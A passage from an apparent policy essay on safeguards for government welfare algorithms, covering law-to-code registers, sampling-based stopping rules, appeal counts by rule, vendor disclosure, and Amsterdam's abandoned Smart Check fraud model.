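The register works like an index. In the invented benefit law, which doesn't count travel costs repaid by an employer as income, one row would name the section containing the exclusion, the business rule, the code that applies it and a test case. The test could be a recipient with $300 in wages and $80 in repaid travel costs, whose benefit should fall by $50. A program without the exclusion would take off $90 and fail the test, so staff could find the error before any letters went out.

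Staff can also start from the code. If a line reduces people's payments and no section of the Act permits it, that line's row has an empty cell. Deloitte could not reliably trace the Australian job seeker penalties between law and code. In Robodebt, officials would have had no section to cite for treating averaged income as proof of a debt. But managers who removed mention of averaging from a ministerial brief might have filled in the cell anyway.

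Andrews suggests making the test suite public. A welfare lawyer whose client lost money over repaid travel costs could then check whether anyone had tested that situation. Andrews also wants agencies to identify which rules require human judgement. In the register, such a rule would need a test confirming that the program waits for an official to decide.

Joint sign-off keeps the register up to date. Changes to the law must trigger this sign-off, as well as changes to the software. When the Australian Parliament replaced "must" with "may" in the section on cancelling payments, nobody changed the code, so a sign-off triggered only by software releases would have missed the problem.

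New Zealand's welfare ministry, the Ministry of Social Development, has a similar procedure for algorithms it uses in daily operations. Under its *Governance Guide Model Development Lifecycle* (2021), a project passes three approval gates. Separate owners for analytics, business, IT, communication and ethics approve their parts, a technical advisory group reviews the whole, and one named person authorises the launch. Giving one person the final decision makes it harder for everyone to assume someone else has checked.

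The New Zealand guide covers legal risks, but its list of signatures does not include a separate one for a lawyer. A benefits agency should add one, and the lawyer should personally run test cases, which half of the law students in the bankruptcy experiment did not do. The guide describes well who should approve what, but it is not evidence that the approvals prevent errors.

### A stopping rule for the first notices

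Before the first notices go out, the agency can hold the whole batch while officers work through a random sample from scratch. Suppose they check 150 decisions, and the agency stops the release if they find eight or more errors. If a proportion p of all the decisions is wrong, the binomial formula gives the chance that the sample contains exactly k errors:

P(k) = C(150, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(150 − k)

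C(150, k) is the number of ways to choose k decisions from 150. The release goes ahead if the officers find seven errors or fewer, so:

chance of stopping = 1 − [P(0) + P(1) + … + P(7)]

If 2% of decisions are wrong, the terms in brackets add up to 0.989, and the rule stops the release 1.1% of the time. If 10% are wrong, the terms add up to 0.014, and the rule stops the release 98.6% of the time.

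The next table changes the sample size but keeps the limit at the same proportion of the sample, about 5.3%.

| Decisions checked | Errors that stop the release | Chance of stopping if 2% are wrong | If 5% are wrong | If 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 4 | 6.4% | 52% | 95.0% |
| 150 | 8 | 1.1% | 48% | 98.6% |
| 300 | 16 | 0.04% | 43% | 99.9% |

With a larger sample, the agency is less likely to stop a program with a 2% error rate and less likely to release one with a 10% error rate. But it is slightly more likely to release a program with a 5% error rate, because that rate is just inside the limit. In a run of 20,000 notices, a 5% error rate means 1,000 wrong notices. An agency that considers this unacceptable should set a lower limit. Stopping at five errors in 150 would halt the 5% program 87% of the time, but also the 2% program 18% of the time.

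At half an hour per file, one officer would need 75 hours, or ten working days, to check 150 decisions. The officer would detect a very bad program much sooner. In the earlier example, 73% of the flags were false, so the officer would find the eighth error after about 11 files.

The calculation assumes that the officers recognise every error. If they miss half, a 10% error rate will look like 5%, and the chance of stopping the program falls from 98.6% to 48%. If they hold the same mistaken view of the law that was built into the software, as Services Australia's quality checkers did, they will find nothing wrong.

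Random samples are also poor at finding faults that affect few people. If only one notice in 100 involves repaid travel costs, a random sample of 150 has a 22% chance of including none. Even if the sample includes two or three, the total may stay well below eight. The agency should therefore deliberately add unusual cases, and stop if it finds even one misreading of the law.

### Where the caseworker's check can fail

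Once decisions go out regularly, the agency depends more on caseworkers. In the Dutch city that uses the welfare program Avola, caseworkers make the final decision. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* used STPA, the hazard analysis based on STAMP, to work out how this safeguard could fail. The eight participants were four city employees, two researchers from the municipal ombudsman's office and two people from civil society groups. None was a caseworker or an Avola programmer, so the study identifies plausible failures but doesn't establish how often they happen.

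In one study's scenario, Avola uses an outdated government record and wrongly finds a person ineligible. The caseworker could correct the result, but she thinks Avola simply applies the law, so she doesn't look for errors in the data. She may also be short of time. If she disagrees with the result, she may have to write a report, and quality-control staff may then check whether her disagreement was justified.

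Such a report could discourage the overrides it is meant to record. If accepting a result takes one click and rejecting it takes 15 minutes, an officer with four and a half minutes for each case will accept too many results. A better form would offer a few common reasons, such as "income record out of date", and leave room for a sentence of explanation. Quality staff should also sample cases where caseworkers agreed with the software, since otherwise they would review only the disagreements.

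A rejected applicant can complain to the city. Staff sort complaints by department and pass each one to the responsible caseworker, who may correct the error without learning that other cases contain it too. The city did not track error rates, and in its human rights assessment it described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them. The city sends incident reports to the contractor, but participants could not tell whether these described wrong decisions or only technical faults.

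If nobody adds up the complaints, nobody asks to change the rule, and the contractor has no reason to correct it. A fault could then persist even though caseworkers, applicants and the contractor had all seen signs of it.

### Counting appeals by rule

An agency can avoid some of this by recording the disputed rule in every complaint and appeal. Suppose 500 people appeal against debts and 150 win. The 30% success rate might not worry a manager, but sorting the appeals by rule could show that those disputing one particular rule succeed much more often.

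| Rule in dispute | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid travel costs | 130 | 120 | 92% |
| All other rules | 370 | 30 | 8% |
| Total | 500 | 150 | 30% |

The owner of the travel rule should now correct it and recheck every debt it produced, including those that nobody contested. The agency can only do this if it has a reliable record of which rules contributed to each debt. Robodebt's system lacked such a record.

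People need to know which rule to dispute, though. Stewart proposes a right to rerun a decision with different inputs and see whether the result changes, without access to the code. The woman with the travel money could replace the tax office's $380 with her wages of $300 and see the $1,040 debt disappear. She would then know that she had to prove the source of $80 a fortnight, and could ask her employer for one letter instead of searching through every payslip. Such a right could help with fixed calculations, but it would not have helped people whose data were correct and whose benefit rule was unlawful.

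### What a vendor should have to disclose

A vendor that sells the same product to several agencies may discover a fault before any of them, and the agencies and the public may not hear about it. In Denmark, the company NNIT develops fraud-control algorithms to specifications from ATP, a body that helps run the country's benefit payments. When researchers asked about its contracts, NNIT cited confidentiality and gave no further information, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

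A vendor's own test figures are a poor substitute for disclosure, because a product may perform differently with another agency's data and staff. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from American hospitals. In outside tests, a widely used model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

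The European Union's model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI, updated in 2025, require a supplier that has reason to think its system breaches the clauses to correct it and inform the buyer. Their use is voluntary. A benefits agency could add three terms:

- The vendor must report results that it has reason to think are unlawful or harmful, even if the code follows the specification.
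- It must report relevant faults found at other customers, within a few working days.
- It may not use confidentiality to withhold code or logs from an auditor or a court.

The first term would have covered Michigan's false fraud findings. But a vendor that expects to pay for every fault it reports will report fewer. The contract should therefore require the vendor to disclose faults regardless of who pays for them, and penalize hiding a fault more than having one.

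### Authority to stop and access for outsiders

The official with authority to stop the system should receive the sample results and appeal counts directly from the staff who compile them, because managers with savings targets might otherwise soften or delay the figures. It would also help if notices stopped automatically when errors reached the agreed limit, and the official had to give written reasons for restarting them. Under this rule, Australia's employment department would have had to justify continuing the job seeker cancellations after it received the draft legal advice.

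An agency can stop its software safely only if people can do the work without it. The New Zealand guide warns that staff may lose the skills to make decisions themselves, which could be a problem if a court orders the agency to turn the algorithm off. The guide gives this as an example of a low risk. The risk seems considerably higher in a benefits office, because officials have a strong reason to keep a faulty system running if they know that staff can't calculate next week's payments without it.

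An outside auditor is useful even if the agency has all the other safeguards, because officials may know about a fault and conceal it. Outsiders' access to these systems often depends on luck or goodwill. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent two years trying to obtain the training data, model and code of one European city's welfare risk system. Feathers (2023) reports in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that officials in Rotterdam accidentally sent journalists key information.

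Outsiders can sometimes test a formula without access to the agency's records. In Missouri, legal aid groups, researchers and home care nurses completed assessments for 1,200 patients to estimate how a proposed formula would change their care. This method needs volunteers and a formula that outsiders can run, so it would not have worked for a secret fraud model.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began developing a model with many of these safeguards. At the time, caseworkers reviewed every welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit applicants at home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped that its model, Smart Check, would select fewer people for investigation and that a larger share of the applications it selected would contain errors.

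*Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an *MIT Technology Review* article republished by the Pulitzer Center, is the fullest account of Amsterdam's Smart Check system. Smart Check gave each welfare application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets and previous benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model whose calculations people could follow. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

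The city's data protection officer, a local privacy commission and Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, did not approve it but had no power to block it. The council's comments persuaded the city to drop some characteristics, including age. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the project altogether, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights.

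Amsterdam first tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts re-investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Figures for the original model come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of those flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
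| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |

The last row is the flagged share multiplied by the share of flags that were wrong. For non-Dutch applicants, 53.04% × 33.33% = 17.68%. By this measure, the model was biased against them, although a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. The city judged fairness by this measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This was a reasonable choice, but either group could have used the same figures to support a complaint.

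The model was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city had checked its caseworkers for bias too, which agencies rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. It then adjusted the weight the model gave to past cases based on whether the applicant had a Western nationality. In the next tests, the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants disappeared, and the model seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

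In the summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected Smart Check model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly any more likely to be right. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. Lighthouse Reports also found that it was biased against parents, a bias the city had not tested for.

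In late November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Working safeguards or an unsuitable task?

On one reading, the safeguards worked. The city tested Smart Check on old applications before using it on new ones, measured the results of a small live trial, and gave those results to an official who could end the project. He ended it within months, whereas Robodebt continued for years after its managers saw similar warnings.

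Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thinks the project was a bad idea from the start and that governments should not judge people by predictions based on past behaviour. He had warned that correcting one bias could leave others, for example against migrant women in certain postcodes. Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* quotes the researcher Hilde Weerts, who says that discrimination can really be established only after it has happened, and that it might be better to prevent fraud.

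The pilot is evidence that the safeguards could stop a bad model, but they did not produce a good one. Smart Check was trained to predict which applications investigators would consider worth investigating, a label the city admitted was partly subjective. The training data were also unrepresentative, because more than half of the past cases carried the label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. Lighthouse Reports thinks this explains why the model flagged too many people and that the city could have corrected the problem by raising the 0.56 threshold, but it found the reversed bias harder to explain.

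Chance might account for some of the bias. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 132 women and 108 men, a difference of 22%. Even if the model treated both groups alike, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The real numbers may have been more or less conclusive, but the example shows why the project team wanted another 12 months. It also supports the official's caution, since the team could not assure him that the model did not discriminate.

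The comparison with caseworkers is uncertain too. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model completely replaced the caseworkers' selection, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list, describes a plan in which an enforcement employee would review Smart Check's label after seeing it. If this is what happened, the city could compare Smart Check only with earlier caseworkers' results, which came from different applications.

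Stopping the model returned the work to caseworkers whom the city's tests had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, considers this an evasion. The city promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times. Liu and colleagues argue that agencies should compare an algorithm with the process they would otherwise use. Amsterdam began to make this comparison but has not yet corrected the caseworkers' process.

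De Zwart's objection is much weaker for software that finds people who are entitled to help. Amsterdam has used such a tool since July 2025 to select applicants who qualify for relief from local taxes, according to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool* (2025). An official makes the final decision. The tool can still overlook people, but a wrong selection does not lead to an investigator visiting anyone's home.

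### Audit by remote control

Amsterdam could not legally give journalists its applicants' records, so Lighthouse Reports designed tests that city staff ran on the real data. The city returned only totals for each group, and the journalists found the bias against parents from those totals.

They had to trust the city to run the tests honestly. They found no sign of manipulation, but the city could not reproduce some of its own earlier results, including its split of the data into training and test sets. An auditor with legal powers could avoid these problems by running the code on the city's premises and keeping the exact version of the data.

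Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that Amsterdam handed over its documents as soon as reporters asked, at a time when officials believed they had built a fair system. The city cooperated because it was confident in that system, and agencies that suspect a fault in theirs are less likely to volunteer documents. Auditors therefore need a right of access for the cases where an audit would matter most.

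### Why agencies abandon algorithms

Smart Check ended unusually early. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 algorithms that critics wanted to end, from chatbots to benefit formulas. Their owners had abandoned 24, mostly after putting them into use. Outsiders typically discovered the system or its harms, then gathered evidence, publicised it and confronted the owner, who decided whether to repair or abandon the system.

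Most owners who abandoned an algorithm did so by choice, though publicity often seems to have influenced them. Oregon's human services department had worked on a child maltreatment model for four years, and decided to halt it two weeks after the Associated Press published an article about such tools. When courts forced the decision, it often took years. In the dispute over Idaho's care budgets, recipients' lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice to obtain a settlement.

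Johnson and colleagues chose cases with plenty of public documents, so their sample probably exaggerates the influence of the press. An agency that quietly dropped a model after an internal test would probably not appear in it. A broader search by Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, focused on cancelled government systems. It identified 61 times that governments in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had cancelled or paused a project, according to Carnegie UK (2022), which supported the research. In an early account for The MJ, a British local government magazine, the researchers wrote that the reasons varied and overlapped, and that some agencies had found the systems less useful than expected.

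This suggests that officials who resist the charge that their software is unjust may still agree to stop using it if shown that it does not work. Amsterdam's official had evidence that the city's software was both unjust and ineffective.

Most owners in Johnson and colleagues' study did not reconsider the decisions the algorithm had already influenced. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home care it had cut, but hundreds of others in the same position received nothing. An order to stop should therefore also require the agency to find everyone affected and review their cases. Otherwise, people harmed before the fault became public would be the least likely to benefit from its discovery.

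### Cost, delay and paperwork

The objection about cost is strongest for the register. Australia's job seeker penalties involved more than 370 business rules. If tracing and testing each one took four hours, the work would take 1,480 hours, or about a year for one person, and complicated rules could take much longer. That would still cost far less than the $587 million in compensation for Robodebt. Smart Check's trial was also inexpensive for its purpose. The city had expected the model to save €2.4 million a year, and if that forecast had been right, less than three months of savings would have covered the trial's €535,000 cost.

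Delay does more harm to people waiting for a payment than to people facing a debt notice. The agency should therefore check a sample of approvals after paying them, and hold only decisions that would take something away. Rejected applications are harder to handle because a delay and a wrong refusal both leave an eligible person without money. Checking only a small sample of these and adding staff for the first weeks would reduce the harm.

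Overrides will sometimes be inconsistent. An agency can measure this by giving the same 50 files to two officers and comparing their decisions. The guidance may be unclear if they disagree mostly about one rule, but if they disagree about everything, they probably need more training or less discretion. This does not fully answer the aged care department's objection that money is limited, but if officers record their reasons, the agency can at least check whether they were correcting facts or favouring applicants who argued well.

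Audits can easily become a paperwork exercise. The public entry for Avola recorded only that the city had completed its human rights and data protection assessments, and left out the findings. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* cites research that found some value even in such box-ticking, because it makes an agency list its systems and think about their risks. But an agency can do both without discovering that a rule is wrong.

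An agency can test the checking itself by planting errors. Before officers check the 150 decisions, someone adds 20 files with known mistakes. If the officers find only ten, they are probably also missing about half of the real errors, and the agency should not rely on the stopping rule yet. The planted mistakes need to resemble real ones, including misreadings of the law, or the officers will seem more reliable than they are. The test takes few resources, and officers cannot pass it just by completing a form.

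### Safeguards without outcome evidence

The best evidence concerns trials before full release and the authority to stop a system. Smart Check's pilot revealed faults that earlier tests had missed, and an official acted on them. HMRC's Child Benefit pilot also produced useful figures, but staff then changed the process it had tested. The Allegheny hotline study gives mixed evidence on overrides. Outside audits have found faults, and the maker of the American sepsis model rebuilt it after independent tests. No one in these cases compared similar agencies with and without the safeguard.

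There seems to be no outcome evidence for registers that link law to code, joint sign-off, counting appeals by rule, or requiring vendors to disclose defects. The case for them is inferred from past failures. That inference is fairly strong where one missing connection clearly allowed a fault to continue, as with "must" and "may", but it can't establish how often staff would use the safeguard properly.

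Safeguards and tools that look sensible can fail because people ignore them. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot that randomly gave some caseworkers software for choosing job seekers' training and support programmes. The caseworkers mostly ignored its recommendations. Without the random assignment, the agency might have credited the software with any improvement in employment.

An agency could test a register in a similar way by randomly choosing half of its business rules to enter first. Serious faults are rare, though. Australia's penalty system had only a handful of known ones among its 370 rules, so waiting for enough real faults to compare the two halves could take decades. A quicker trial would use a copy of the system that affects nobody's payments. Researchers could plant 40 legal errors in it, half in rules with register entries and half in rules without them, and measure how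 many errors staff found in each group and how long they took.
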